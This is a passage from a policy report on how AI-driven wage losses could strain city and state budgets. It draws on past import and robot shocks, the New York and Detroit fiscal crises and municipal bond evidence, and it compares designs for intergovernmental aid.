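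For comparison, the New York City Comptroller's *Taking Trump's Tariffs Seriously* estimated in 2025 that a mild recession would eliminate 71,200 jobs and cost the city about $4.3 billion over two fiscal years, while a severe one would eliminate nearly 150,000 jobs and cost more than $10 billion. The Job Replacement scenario costs slightly more than the mild recession, but the loss builds up slowly and doesn't reverse by 2030.

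### What the forecast leaves out

The taxes in the forecast supply $43.6 billion of the $84.4 billion that the city expected to collect in fiscal 2026. The rest includes property tax, the city's largest single source of revenue, which the comptroller's office left out because it responds late to the economy. This is reasonable for a forecast that ends in 2030, but some of the damage to property tax revenue would appear just as the forecast ends.

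A 5 percent fall in property tax revenue would cost the city about $1.9 billion a year, which would nearly double the loss that Job Replacement causes in fiscal 2030. This estimate is based on total property tax revenue of about $39 billion, the amount implied by Mayor Zohran Mamdani's February 2026 proposal to raise the tax by 9.5 percent, which would have brought in $3.70 billion in fiscal 2027.

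The city could raise its tax rates to prevent that loss, but not by much. The proposed increase, which Mamdani dropped, would have used up nearly all of the city's remaining room under a limit in the state constitution, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Comments on New York City's Executive Budget for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The limit depends on a five-year average of property values, so a long fall in values would gradually lower it too.

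The scenarios also cover only revenue, not the cost of helping people who lose their jobs or any savings from AI in city agencies. New York already expects large deficits without an AI shock. The next table adds the scenarios' revenue losses to the gaps that the comptroller's office projected in June. The totals are rough because the two forecasts may use different assumptions.

| $ billion | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028 | Fiscal 2029 | Fiscal 2030 |
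|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap already projected | 1.7 | 8.8 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Gap with Job Replacement | 1.8 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 11.3 |
| Gap with AI Shockwave | 2.8 | 12.6 | 14.5 | 13.6 |

Even in AI Shockwave, about two thirds of the fiscal 2029 gap would exist without any damage from AI. The comptroller's office attributes that part to spending that has grown faster than recurring revenue, even as tax collections set records. The city balanced its 2026 and 2027 budgets partly with about $6 billion of one-time and short-term measures. The largest, a plan to spread out payments for pension debts, saves $2.3 billion over those two years but increases the city's contributions from 2033 to 2037. The city would therefore already have used some of its easiest ways to postpone cuts when an AI shock hit.

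The news since then has been mixed. High profits at the largest banks brought the city billions of dollars in extra tax revenue and reduced its budget gaps (Nahmias, 2026, *Wall Street's record profits boost NYC tax revenues*). Manhattan Institute's *Good Economic News Buoys Mamdani* found that jobs in financial activities had grown by 1.6 percent in the year to May, which would be unlikely if mass office layoffs were beginning. But the city then lost 30,000 private jobs in two months (Curtis, 2026, *NYC Comptroller Sounds Alarm After 30,000 Private-Sector Jobs Left the City*). In November, the state comptroller said the city's budget outlook had improved but warned that volatile markets could slow revenue growth (*DiNapoli urges NYC to build reserves as budget improves*, 2026).

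High bank profits and falling employment would fit the Job Replacement scenario, but two months of job losses are weak evidence and don't show that AI was responsible. The full-year figures will be a better test. Between the end of 2025 and the end of 2026, the city gains 42,000 private jobs in the baseline but loses 13,600 in Job Replacement. AI Shockwave would be harder to rule out, because the city still gains 13,800 jobs in 2026 and the heavy losses begin the following year.

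## Checking the forecast against past job losses and fiscal crises

New York City's scenarios and the imaginary city's budget both depend on assumptions about how far house prices and tax revenue fall when wages do. Economists have measured these effects for earlier job losses caused by Chinese imports and by industrial robots, so a forecaster can compare the assumptions with what happened. Past fiscal crises show how much a government's own borrowing can worsen the damage from job losses.

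### What Chinese imports did to local budgets

Feler and Senses estimated each American labor market's exposure to Chinese competition by dividing the national growth in imports of each product from China among the places that made it. Providence, Rhode Island, which made toys and costume jewelry, faced one of the largest increases, while Orlando, which depends on tourism, faced almost none. From 2000 to 2007, imports grew by $4,310 per worker in the most exposed quarter of labor markets and by $243 in the least exposed quarter.

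Imports can also rise because Americans want more of a product, which would help local producers too. To rule out this effect, Feler and Senses predicted each place's exposure from the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries. They found little sign that the exposed places had already been declining in the 1980s. The table shows the ten-year effect of an extra $1,000 of imports per worker, compared with less exposed places.

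| Outcome | Effect of an extra $1,000 of imports per worker |
|---|---|
| Wage and salary income per adult | −2.1% ($549 a year) |
| Government benefits per adult | +2.1% ($17 a year) |
| Median house value | −5.4% ($7,660) |
| Median rent | −2.5% ($187 a year) |
| Number of businesses with more than 500 workers | −2.9% |
| Local tax revenue per resident | −1.7% |
| State and federal grants per resident | No clear change |
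| Total local spending per resident | About −1% |
| Spending on public housing | −6.8% |
| Spending on public transport | −2.4% |
| Spending on police and fire services | No clear change |
| Property crime | +3.5% |

Benefits replaced only about 3% of lost pay, or $17 of every $549. Local governments had less money just as rising poverty and unemployment left more residents needing help. They kept police budgets steady, but property crime rose. Schools had more pupils per teacher, partly because young people stayed in school longer when they saw fewer jobs for unskilled workers.

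These figures come from the working paper, and the version Feler and Senses published in 2017 reaches the same conclusions. Wang, Spreen and Yang (2022) rebuilt the sample in several ways in *A Replication of “Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods”* and found that the published results generally held.

They also looked at accounts that the original study had left out. Much of the fall in spending came from fixed assets, which include buildings and roads, and governments that faced more import competition lost more of their cash and financial investments. Residents don't notice much of this kind of adjustment for years, and a forecaster who checked only whether these governments had balanced their budgets would have missed it.

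### Testing the worked budget

The imaginary city's wages fell by 7 percent, a little over three times the 2.1 percent fall in the import study. If the study's other effects scaled up in proportion, home values would fall by about 18 percent and tax revenue by about 5.6 percent. The worked budget assumed that home values would fall by only 5 percent. The city lost 3.8 percent of its tax revenue in the version where officials raised property tax rates to make up 60 percent of the loss.

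The assumption about homes therefore looks too mild, probably because the worked budget left out buyers' expectations of slower rent growth. In the study, rents fell by 2.5 percent but house values fell by 5.4 percent, as the capitalization formula predicts if buyers expect rents to keep growing more slowly.

With an 18 percent fall in home values, the imaginary city would lose $63 million of property tax on homes, on top of $40 million on offices and $15 million of sales and wage tax. If tax rates stayed the same, the total loss would be $118 million, or 11.8 percent of its tax revenue. If officials made up 60 percent of the $103 million in lost property tax, the total loss would be about $56 million, or 5.6 percent. This is close to the loss scaled up from the import study, but only by coincidence, because the losses come from different taxes. In the study, sales, income and vehicle taxes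 accounted for about half of the lost tax revenue, even though property tax supplied four fifths of all tax revenue. That implies property tax fell by about 1 percent and the other taxes by about 4 percent.

Property taxes fell 1 percent when house values fell 5.4 percent. That is an elasticity of about 0.2, which is reassuring because it is in the middle of the range of zero to 0.4 from studies of house prices. Other taxes fell about twice as fast as wages, which is more worrying. One possible reason is that when a factory closes, it stops buying supplies and the businesses around it shrink too. An employer that replaces its analysts with software stays open and keeps buying supplies, so sales tax might hold up better under decoupling than it did in factory towns.

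Scaling up these results requires caution for two reasons. First, house values rose almost everywhere between 1990 and 2007, so the 18 percent means that homes would be worth that much less than otherwise, and owners might see only slow growth. Second, a shock three times as large could do more than three times the damage if it left a place's employers and shops unable to survive.

### Robots, computers and the first evidence on AI

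Industrial robots are a closer match for decoupling than imports, because they raise output per worker while reducing employment and wages in the places that use them. *Industrial automation and local public goods* (Spreen, Wang and Yang, 2025) found that state and local governments more exposed to automation lost significant revenue per resident and cut their spending. The cuts were mainly to schools, chiefly because states reduced their support, and pupils' test scores fell.

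Rising productivity therefore did not protect public budgets in those places, perhaps because the extra profits went to shareholders elsewhere. The study's main results don't show where the profits went.

Grants to local governments held steady on average during the import shock, but state school aid fell with the spread of robots. *Inequality in Public School Expenditures across Space and Time* (Biolsi, Craig and colleagues, 2018) found that states protect school spending almost completely, though slowly, when one district's income falls, but that spending is highly sensitive to statewide income. This probably explains the difference, because car plants use a large share of industrial robots and a few states have many of those plants.

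Robots affected crime in much the same way as imports, but the effect was small. In *Robots and Crime* (2025), Liang, Sabia and Dave estimate that a 10 percent increase in exposure to robots raised arrests for property crime by 0.2 to 0.3 percent and had little effect on violent crime.

Evidence from Europe is less pessimistic. Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis (2022), in *Automation and Taxation*, studied 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016. They split tax revenue into taxes on labor, capital and goods, and examined how each changed as robots and information technology spread.

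| Technology | 1995–2007 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | Total tax revenue fell, with less income going to both workers and owners | No effect on taxes |
| Information technology | Employment fell but wages and total labor income rose, and total tax revenue did not change | Capital income and services grew, with no effect on taxes |

Hötte and colleagues conclude that it may be shortsighted to worry about public budgets based only on a technology's early years. AI is more like information technology than robots, because AI and information technology can both do office work. If AI also raised the pay of the workers who remained, a typical national government might lose no revenue.

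The study compares only 19 countries, and its later period includes the financial crisis, although the researchers tested whether the crisis explained the results. It also measures whole countries, where gains in one city offset losses in another. The government of the losing city can't tax the other city's gains, as a national government can.

Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, found that employment and wages fell more in American labor markets where firms adopted more AI. But comparing places can't show the effect on the whole country, so Huang estimated it with a multi-region model. In the model, each additional firm per thousand that adopts AI changes the share of the population with a job by between −0.20 and +0.15 percentage points, depending on how much money AI saves. The national effect could therefore be positive or negative, even though places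 that adopted more AI clearly did worse than others.

Bonfiglioli et al. (2024) also found that exposure to AI reduced local employment, but low-skill and production workers were hurt most, and employment grew for the highest-paid. Most of their data come from before ChatGPT, when AI was much worse at professional work. The National League of Cities' *Local Economies in Motion* (September 2026) cited Stanford research that found only a modest effect on total employment. Workers in the most exposed occupations were not losing jobs faster than others, and firms that adopted AI had increased employment by 10 percent over two years. But growing firms may simply be more likely to buy AI, and the evidence for younger workers was less clear.

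### Where AI could break the pattern

If AI did displace well-paid workers, cities would lose more tax per job at first than they did when imports displaced workers, and would face the extra demand for services later. Imports reduced the share of households earning more than $60,000 and increased the share earning less than $30,000, so demand for public housing and other help grew quickly. A lawyer with savings may not need help from the city for years.

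An office-job shock would be centered in big cities, whereas imports did the most harm in manufacturing areas. A state can usually use taxes from its richest city to help a struggling factory town, but it would have much more trouble if the shock began in that city. New York State and Illinois, for example, each depend heavily on one metropolitan area.

Migration could also affect revenue. Feler and Senses found that people did not leave the places most exposed to imports, so total revenue fell along with revenue per resident. College graduates tend to move more readily when local jobs disappear. Suppose a city has 100,000 households that pay an average of $10,000 in tax, and 5,000 households that each pay $20,000 leave. Revenue per household falls by about 5 percent, but total revenue falls by 10 percent. The city saves some money by serving fewer people, but its pensions and bonds cost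 as much as before. A forecast for AI should therefore track total revenue.

The last difference, a more hopeful one, is that most of the leading AI companies are American, so the federal government and some states could tax their profits. When Americans bought furniture from China instead of North Carolina, much of the income from making it left the country, although American retailers and shoppers gained. With AI, there would be more money for a rescue than there was in the 2000s, if Congress and state legislatures chose to provide one. Agrawal and Fox also predict that AI will help governments deliver services more cheaply, which imports did not do.

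### How a shortfall becomes a crisis

Most governments that lose revenue never come close to default. Those that do have usually spent years covering their deficits with temporary measures before closing them. If the city in the worked budget runs a deficit of $52.5 million a year and has $100 million in reserves, the reserves last a little less than two years. Suppose the city then skips $52.5 million a year in pension contributions for three years. With an assumed investment return of 7 percent a year, it would then owe the pension fund about $169 million, and repaying that over 20 years would cost about $16 million a year.

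Five years after the shock, residents may not have noticed any cuts, but the reserves are gone and the yearly deficit has grown by 30 percent, to about $68 million. Postponing repairs also raises later costs, because a leaking roof eventually damages the building under it.

The city then has to raise taxes or cut services by more than it would have had to at the start. Some people leave, and those who stay have to pay for the same pensions and bonds. If a tenth of households leave, the cost for each remaining household rises by 11 percent.

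Cities that lose workers also tend to borrow more. In *Municipal Finance and Labor Mobility*, Gao and Gao used the audited accounts of the 1,200 largest American cities from 2008 to 2021. A 1 percent fall in a city's working-age population went with a 0.7 percent cut in its property tax rate and a 0.9 percent rise in its leverage, or reliance on debt. When they looked only at population changes caused by Chinese import competition, the effects rose to 1.9 and 4 percent.

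In one version of the worked budget, officials raise property tax rates. Studies of house prices support that version, but Gao and Gao's results suggest that officials may lower rates when workers are leaving, perhaps because they fear driving out more. Their model estimates that higher taxes cause relatively few people to move, which implies that the fear is exaggerated. The paper is preliminary, but a forecaster should at least test a case in which tax rates don't rise.

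Lenders can turn this slow decline into an emergency if a city depends on short-term notes, because it has to find new lenders every few months and runs out of cash as soon as they refuse. A city with only long-term, fixed-rate debt can go for years without a new loan.

### New York City in 1975

New York City lost about 600,000 jobs between 1969 and 1977, roughly one in six. Nearly half of the lost jobs were in manufacturing. About a tenth of the city's residents left during the 1970s, and the national recession of 1973–75 reduced its revenue further.

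But the city's spending had also roughly tripled in the decade before 1975, partly because of inflation. New York ran public hospitals and a free university, and it paid part of the cost of welfare and Medicaid, which most states don't require of their cities. It covered the growing gap by borrowing. City officials issued short-term notes against expected taxes and grants, some of which never arrived. They also charged running costs to the capital budget, which was meant for construction. By 1975 the city owed about $14 billion, including nearly $6 billion of short-term debt.

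In the spring of 1975, banks stopped selling New York City's notes to investors, and the city could no longer repay old notes by issuing new ones. New York State set up a corporation to borrow on the city's behalf and a board to control its budget. The pension funds of city employees bought bonds that other investors didn't want. President Gerald Ford refused to help at first, but Congress later approved seasonal loans of up to $2.3 billion a year. The city cut tens of thousands of jobs, raised the subway fare from 35 to 50 cents and began charging tuition at its university. It did not sell long-term bonds to the public again until 1981.

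New York had to shrink its budget because it lost jobs, but it had to do so within months mostly because of its short-term debt and the accounting that had concealed its deficits. St. Louis had a far worse decline, losing 27 percent of its residents in the 1970s, and did not default. State law now requires New York City to balance its budget under standard accounting rules, so the same kind of crisis is unlikely to happen again. An AI shock would be more likely to cause several years of painful cuts than a sudden loss of cash.

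### Detroit before its 2013 bankruptcy

Detroit's population fell from 1.85 million in 1950 to about 714,000 in 2010, and its factory jobs fell from nearly 300,000 to fewer than 30,000. Many of the people and employers who left moved only to the suburbs. The region's population in 2010 was not far below its 1970 level, but the city could no longer tax most of the region's property.

Detroit introduced a 1 percent income tax in 1962 and had tripled the rate for residents by the early 1980s. Its property tax rates were among the highest of any large American city, and by 2011 the owners of nearly half of its taxable properties were not paying their bills. A fixed levy guarantees revenue only if owners can pay it and think their homes are worth keeping.

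Detroit also borrowed about $1.4 billion in 2005 and 2006 to cover shortfalls in its pension funds, and signed contracts with banks to fix the interest rate. When market interest rates fell sharply after 2008, those contracts became very costly. The city's falling credit rating gave the banks the right to demand payment at once, so Detroit pledged its casino taxes to them instead. Michigan, which had its own budget problems, cut the revenue it shared with the city.

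Detroit filed for bankruptcy in July 2013 with about $18 billion of debts and other obligations, the largest municipal bankruptcy in American history. It emerged in December 2014 after shedding about $7 billion. Retired city workers accepted smaller pensions, and some lenders recovered only a fraction of what the city owed them.

Job losses contributed much more to Detroit's crisis than to New York's. Even an excellent government would have struggled to maintain a city built for 1.85 million people on the taxes of 714,000, many of them poor. But the pension borrowing made the failure larger and probably earlier. Gao and Gao's model suggests that Detroit could have substantially reduced its debt, and perhaps avoided bankruptcy, if it had declared a fiscal emergency early and kept investing in essential infrastructure to retain residents.

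The model was also applied to Janesville, Wisconsin, where General Motors stopped making cars in 2008. Its recommendations roughly matched what the city did, including an early revaluation of property. But a model fitted to past data is weak evidence of what would have happened, and Janesville had far fewer old debts to pay.

### State and local budgets after 2008

The recession that began in December 2007 reduced revenue almost everywhere at once. In the spring of 2009, state tax collections were about 17 percent lower than a year earlier. State and local governments eventually cut roughly 700,000 jobs, and Congress sent the states well over $100 billion to limit the cuts.

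Yet very few places went bankrupt, and those that did generally had other problems. Jefferson County, Alabama, had borrowed billions for its sewers in deals tainted by corruption. Stockton, California, had promised free health care to retired employees and had borrowed $125 million for its pension fund in 2007, just before share prices crashed. Many other California cities had a similar collapse in house prices but had made fewer promises, and they stayed solvent.

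The damage to investment lasted longer. State and local debt fell from 20 percent of GDP in 2009 to less than 12 percent in 2025, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's *Investment Strategy in China and America* (2026). Net investment, which is new construction and equipment minus the wear on what already exists, was 0.7 percent of GDP in 2025. Governments would have had to invest another $110 billion that year to match the 2005 share. The institute also blames flat federal grants, rising construction costs and slow permits, so the recession was only part of the cause.

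State and local governments have less debt relative to the economy than they did in 2009, so they have more room to borrow. But they may have less room to postpone investment, because they have already been doing that for 15 years. Temporary measures were often enough after 2008 because employment and tax revenue recovered, but they would not be enough if AI reduced wages permanently.

### What bond investors have priced in

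A bond's yield is the annual return an investor gets at its current price. If investors believed AI would damage a city's finances, they would demand a higher yield on its bonds. *Essays on Responsible and Sustainable Finance* (2024) puts the municipal default rate at only about 0.08 percent, but attributes at least 74 percent of the extra yield on the average municipal bond to default risk. Yields should therefore respond to news about a city's economy long before the city defaults.

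So far, American investors seem to have treated AI as good news. *The Local Effects of Artificial Intelligence Investments* (Andreadis, Kalotychou and colleagues, 2024) compared 239,024 bonds issued between 2015 and 2021. It used each county's earlier mix of occupations to predict how quickly employers there would start advertising for people with AI skills. Where such advertisements increased by one standard deviation (a typical difference between counties), yields on new bonds were about 0.22 percentage points lower. The effect was strongest for long-term and low-rated bonds, which are the most sensitive to a local economy's future. County revenue also rose, mainly from property tax.

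The size of the effect is doubtful. The draft gives two different values for the underlying estimate, and the other would imply a reduction of about 0.14 points. A simple comparison shows a much smaller gap, with average yields of 2.07 percent in the third of the sample with the most AI hiring and 2.13 percent in the third with the least. The direction looks more certain, because a later version, summarized in the American Economic Association's *The Local Dynamic Effects of AI and Technological Change* (2025), also finds significantly lower yields, mostly in counties where the largest firms are less dominant.

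The study measures AI hiring, not AI job losses. A Philadelphia law firm that buys an AI subscription and lets its junior lawyers go may never advertise an AI job. Andreadis, Kalotychou and colleagues (2025) found in *Local Heterogeneity in Artificial Intelligence Jobs over Time and Space* that AI hiring grows fastest in places with many science and engineering graduates, many patents and a shortage of workers. These places are most likely to gain from AI, so their cheap borrowing is weak evidence about cities that might lose.

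The pattern may not hold abroad either. Dougherty and Makridis (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and local debt*, studied Belgium, Canada, Germany, Spain and Sweden. In a simple comparison, yields were 1.64 percentage points higher for each additional percentage point in the share of job postings that mentioned AI. That probably reflects mainly timing, since AI hiring and interest rates both rose sharply after 2021. After they accounted for differences between countries and years, the effect shrank to 0.13 points and was no longer statistically significant. It grew when they added economic controls, but became negative and again insignificant when they compared each region only with itself over time.

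The study had only 152 observations and presents its results as correlations, not proof of cause. According to the study, many of these governments borrow through shared agencies or have a national government's backing, so investors have less reason to study each local economy. American cities rarely have that protection, so an AI shock should show up more clearly in their bond prices.

Nobody appears to have tested the most important question here, whether investors demand higher yields from cities with many office workers whom AI could replace. The program of Brookings' *15th Annual Municipal Finance Conference* (2026) had no paper on this, and its only session on AI was about governments' own use of the technology. According to Brookings, one of the speakers, Yunjoo An of Indiana University, has found that protecting local government revenue against falls lowers the extra yield investors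 demand. If that holds for AI shocks, cities with a levy-based property tax should find it easier to borrow after one than cities that rely on wage or sales taxes.

Investors may demand higher yields from a county after it attracts a large employer. *Essays on Responsible and Sustainable Finance* also compares counties that used subsidies to win major corporate investments between 2005 and 2018 with counties that narrowly lost them. The winners' bond yields rose by 0.07 percentage points within a year, and counties that had less room to borrow paid more. A city that hopes to replace lost wage tax by subsidizing a data center should allow for higher borrowing costs.

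### Signs of stress in 2026

Municipal bonds entered 2026 in good condition. A speaker at an event held by Penn IUR, the University of Pennsylvania's urban research institute, said that 2025 could have the fewest defaults since 2009. The speaker partly credited inflation, which had raised tax revenue and hidden other problems. Fitch Ratings' *U.S. States, Locals Face Shifting Headwinds with Strong Resilience* (2025) expected most governments to cope, but named layoffs and a slowdown in technology investment among the risks. Such a slowdown could lower share prices, which would reduce income tax revenue in California and New York.

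By May, the head of municipal bonds at the investment company BlackRock was warning that the market had become "less forgiving," according to Bloomberg's *BlackRock Expects Increased Downgrades for State Borrowers* (2026). State revenue was weakening, and rainy day fund capacity had shrunk for the first time since the Great Recession. Breckinridge's *Mid-Year Municipal Market Outlook 2026* (2026) reported that Los Angeles, New York and Chicago had all received negative rating actions in the first half of the year.

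None of this is good evidence that AI has begun to damage public finances. BlackRock blamed the end of pandemic aid, slower tax collections and rising costs. Breckinridge found that most downgrades were in education, where enrollment is falling and schools have spent their one-time federal money. But an AI shock would also do the most harm in education, since the robot study found that schools bore most of the cuts.

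## Designing state and federal aid that would replace lost revenue

State and federal aid supplies about 35 percent of local general revenue, but it did little to protect localities from earlier job losses. According to Feler and Senses, the aid formulas did not account for losses from Chinese imports because they used population and poverty figures from census years. States supplied 85 percent of the aid, so it shrank when a whole state lost income.

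State and federal aid can shrink even without a local economic shock. *Communities in Fiscal Distress* (1990), a study by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that this aid fell from 40 percent of local revenue in 1977 to 31 percent in 1987.

A better grant would need rules for what triggers it, what its formula measures, who pays for it and what conditions apply. Those rules depend on whether the grant is meant to help poor governments or governments that have just lost revenue.

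### Equalization and insurance

An equalization grant brings governments with weak tax bases closer to the average. In its simplest form:

grant per resident = standard tax rate × (average tax base per resident − own tax base per resident)

An insurance grant pays a government when its own revenue or economy shrinks, whatever its starting wealth. The table compares the two for a small city, using a standard tax rate of 2 percent. The insurance grant replaces the city's whole loss.

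| Per resident | Before | Only this city's base falls | Every base falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tax base | $50,000 | $50,000 | $46,000 |
| City's tax base | $40,000 | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| City's own tax revenue | $800 | $720 | $720 |
| Equalization grant | $200 | $280 | $200 |
| Revenue with equalization | $1,000 | $1,000 | $920 |
| Insurance grant | $0 | $80 | $80 |
| Revenue with insurance instead | $800 | $800 | $800 |

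Equalization grants protect a city when its own tax base falls, but not when every city's base falls by the same amount. If a city's base is $10,000 below the average and only that city's base falls by $4,000, its grant rises by $80, which replaces the lost revenue. If every base falls by $4,000, the city is still $10,000 below the average, so its grant doesn't change.

It also works less well for a large city, because a fall in the city's own base lowers the state average. If the city had 40 percent of the state's residents, a $4,000 fall in its base would lower the average by $1,600. The grant would rise by only $48 and replace three fifths of the lost revenue.

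A rich city whose base fell from $60,000 to $56,000 a resident would lose the same $80 but might get nothing, because its base would still be above the average. Many of the office jobs that AI could replace are in cities like this, so an equalization program might miss the places that lost the most revenue.

### What triggers the aid

Congress can vote on aid in each crisis, but that takes time. It passed the Recovery Act about 15 months after the 2007 recession began, and by then 19 states had restricted Medicaid eligibility or proposed to, according to GAO's *Medicaid* (2011).

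An automatic trigger avoids this delay, but it has to respond to the right event. In 1980 Congress authorized up to $1 billion a year of recession aid for states and localities, to start only after real output and real wages had both fallen for two consecutive quarters. The Congressional Research Service's *General Revenue Sharing* reports that the program never paid out, despite a severe recession in 1981 and 1982. Output and wages both fell in two quarters of those years, but the two quarters were not consecutive.

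That trigger could never start the aid if output rose while wages fell. A trigger based on wages alone would have started the aid in 1981, when real wages fell in each of the first three quarters.

GAO proposed a different trigger in 2011. Aid would begin when the share of adults with jobs had fallen in at least 26 states. The federal government would then pay a larger share of each state's Medicaid costs, with the increase based on how much the state's unemployment had risen and its total wages had fallen. In the 2007 recession, this aid would have begun in January 2008, more than a year before Congress acted. GAO reported in February 2026 that Congress had not enacted the proposal.

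The wage part of GAO's formula suits decoupling well, but the trigger doesn't, because it requires the share of adults with jobs to fall in enough states. If displaced analysts took worse-paid jobs, wages would fall while that share stayed the same. If the losses were concentrated in 15 states, no state would get aid. The aid would also end soon after employment was no longer falling in enough states, even if wages never recovered.

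A slow loss is even harder to detect. In the earlier example, slower payroll growth left Columbus with about 14 percent less wage tax revenue than it would otherwise have collected, but revenue never fell from one year to the next. A grant that required a drop from the previous year would therefore never pay the city anything.

The alternative is to compare revenue with its earlier trend. The Treasury did this under the American Rescue Plan Act, the main pandemic aid law of 2021. In its final rules, it compared a government's actual revenue with its pre-pandemic revenue plus growth of at least 5.2 percent a year, so a government could report a loss while its revenue was rising. The reported loss affected how freely the government could spend its grant, but not the size of the grant. A trend comparison would detect the slow loss in Columbus, but it could also oblige Congress to pay California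 whenever a stock market boom ended.

### What the formula measures

The largest federal grant to states is the Medicaid match, the share of each state's Medicaid costs that the federal government pays. For most services:

federal share = 1 − 0.45 × (state income per person ÷ national income per person)²

The share can't go below 50 percent or above 83 percent. For fiscal 2027 it ranges from 50 percent in ten states, including California and New York, to 77.32 percent in Mississippi, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Federal Financial Participation in State Assistance Expenditures* (2025). The next table applies the formula to three changes in income, treating each state as too small to affect the national average.

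| Federal share of Medicaid costs | Fiscal 2027 | Only this state's income falls 5% | Every state's income falls 5% | Income rises 5% everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 65.1% | 68.5% | 65.1% | 68.4% |
| Texas | 58.5% | 62.6% | 58.5% | 62.4% |
| California | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The match works like an equalization grant. In the second column's scenario, Ohio would receive another $340 million a year for each $10 billion its program spent on these services. But if incomes fell by the same percentage everywhere, Ohio would get nothing extra. The Mercatus Center's *Medicaid’s Flawed Response to Economic Downturns* also points out this weakness. If AI raised incomes elsewhere and left Ohio behind, as in the last column, Ohio's federal share would rise even though its own income hadn't fallen.

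California would get no help in any of these cases, because the 50 percent minimum already gives it more than the formula would. Its income per person was 119.3 percent of the national average in 2025, according to figures published by the Iowa Legislature. Income per person would have to fall by about 12 percent relative to the national average before California's federal share began to rise.

Medicaid's matching formula uses a measure of personal income that includes wages, dividends, interest, rent and government benefits but not capital gains, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid’s Federal Medical Assistance Percentage (FMAP)* (2025). If a state's residents lost $1 billion in wages and gained $1 billion in dividends, its federal share would stay the same, even if its cities could tax wages but not dividends. Medicaid benefits also count as income, so a state looks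 slightly richer when more of its residents rely on the program.

The income figures are also old. The fiscal 2028 shares use incomes from 2023 to 2025, according to the Iowa Legislature. If wages fell in 2027, that year's incomes would not affect the shares until October 2029, and would then be only one of the three years averaged.

Federal Medicaid funding responds much faster when more people enroll, because the federal government pays its share of every additional bill. If 10,000 people joined and each cost $8,000 a year, the total would be $80 million, and a state with a 50 percent share would pay $40 million. In states that have expanded Medicaid to most low-income adults, the federal government pays 90 percent of the cost for that group, so the state would pay only $8 million if all 10,000 belonged to it. This funding helps a state with rising Medicaid costs but does not replace lost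 revenue.

General revenue sharing, which gave states and localities more than $83 billion between 1972 and 1986, used a broader formula. A state got more if it had more people, lower income per person or higher taxes as a share of its residents' personal income. Congress included this last measure, called tax effort, to discourage states from cutting their own taxes and relying on federal money.

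If wages fell while profits rose, a grant formula that rewards tax effort, measured as tax revenue divided by total income, could penalize states that lost revenue without cutting taxes. Suppose a state taxes wages but not dividends, and its residents' income shifts from wages to dividends. Its tax revenue falls while total income stays the same, so its measured effort falls and its grant shrinks. A better formula would calculate what each government could raise by applying standard tax rates to the bases it is allowed to tax.

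### Who pays

A state can spread a loss among its cities, but it can't replace revenue that all of them lose, because its own revenue falls at the same time. The federal government can borrow, and it can tax profits and dividends wherever in the country the owners live. Davis estimates that a fall in state tax revenue like the one in the 2001 recession would now cost states about $64 billion a year, and a fall like the one after 2007 would cost them about $158 billion a year. Replacing half of those losses would cost the federal government $32 billion to $79 billion a year.

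Whether the federal government could afford this aid depends on whether AI raises federal revenue, as Iselin and Nunn think possible, or reduces it by displacing workers, as Price and Suresh warn.

Canada's federal government uses national taxes to fund equalization grants to provinces. It estimates how much each province could raise per resident by applying average tax rates to personal income, business income, consumption, property and part of its natural resource revenue. Provinces below the average receive grants, which they can spend as they like. The grants total about C$26 billion a year.

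Canada's total equalization payments to poorer provinces have grown in line with the national economy since 2009. If AI raised output while wages stagnated, the total would keep growing, but it wouldn't grow faster if the gap between rich and poor provinces widened. The formula also uses data that are two to four years old, so payments would be slow to reflect a province's lost revenue.

Canada also has an insurance grant, the Fiscal Stabilization Program. It pays a province whose non-resource revenue falls by more than 5 percent in a year, excluding the effect of changes in tax rates. Until 2020 it paid at most C$60 a resident. Alberta received only about C$250 million after oil prices crashed in the mid-2010s, although its revenue had fallen by billions. The limit has since risen to C$170 a resident and grows with the economy, but the program still pays nothing if revenue declines gradually,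 by 5 percent or less each year.

Paying for equalization can cause resentment. Albertans help fund it through federal taxes, but their province hasn't received a payment since the 1960s. In a 2021 referendum, 62 percent of voters there supported removing the principle of equalization from the constitution.

Sweden illustrates how falling wages and rising profits could affect local governments that can tax only one kind of income. Its municipalities and regions tax earned income, mainly wages and pensions, at a combined rate of about 32 percent. Only the national government taxes capital income and company profits. Suppose a company stops paying a salary of 100 kronor, and the 31 kronor of payroll contributions due on it, to an employee who earns too little to owe national income tax. The company then pays out all the resulting profit as dividends.

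| Kronor | Owners live in Sweden | Owners live abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal and regional income tax | −32 | −32 |
| Payroll contributions | −31 | −31 |
| National tax on the extra profit (20.6%) | +27 | +27 |
| National tax on dividends (30%) | +31 | 0 |
| Change for the national government | +27 | −4 |

The example leaves out tax credits and any Swedish withholding tax on dividends sent abroad. If the owners are Swedish, the national government gains most of what the municipality and region lose and could reimburse them for most of the loss, but if the owners are foreign, every level of government loses revenue.

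Sweden has a strong equalization system, which brings poorer municipalities close to a guaranteed 115 percent of the average tax base per resident. But if wages fell everywhere, the average would fall and the guaranteed amount would fall with it. Parliament would have to vote for more money, as it did during the pandemic.

### What conditions apply

Conditions on how a government spends a grant are hard to enforce. A city that must spend its grant on police can use it to pay officers it already employs and spend the savings on something else. Congress at first limited local revenue sharing grants to areas such as public safety, transportation and health, but dropped the list in 1976 for this reason.

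A state can also use a grant to replace its own taxes. In an illustration from the Congressional Research Service, a state receives $10, cuts its taxes by $5 and spends only $5 more. Congress tried to prevent this in 2021 by barring states from using that year's federal aid to pay for tax cuts. Several states sued, and federal courts blocked the ban for many of them, partly because they found it too vague.

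A clear condition about results can work better. To receive the extra Medicaid money in 2009, states that had newly restricted who could enroll had to reverse those restrictions, and they did. A grant for decoupling could similarly require a state to maintain its aid to schools, which bore most of the cuts in the robot study.

Federal aid for cities also needs to bypass the state budget. Revenue sharing reserved two thirds of each state's grant for local governments until 1980, then excluded state governments. But the formula first divided the local money among county areas, so similar cities in the same state could receive different amounts if they were in different counties.

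### What the pandemic aid bought

In 2020 and 2021 Congress gave state and local governments nearly $1 trillion. It set most of the amounts before anyone knew how much revenue those governments would lose, and most of them lost far less than expected.

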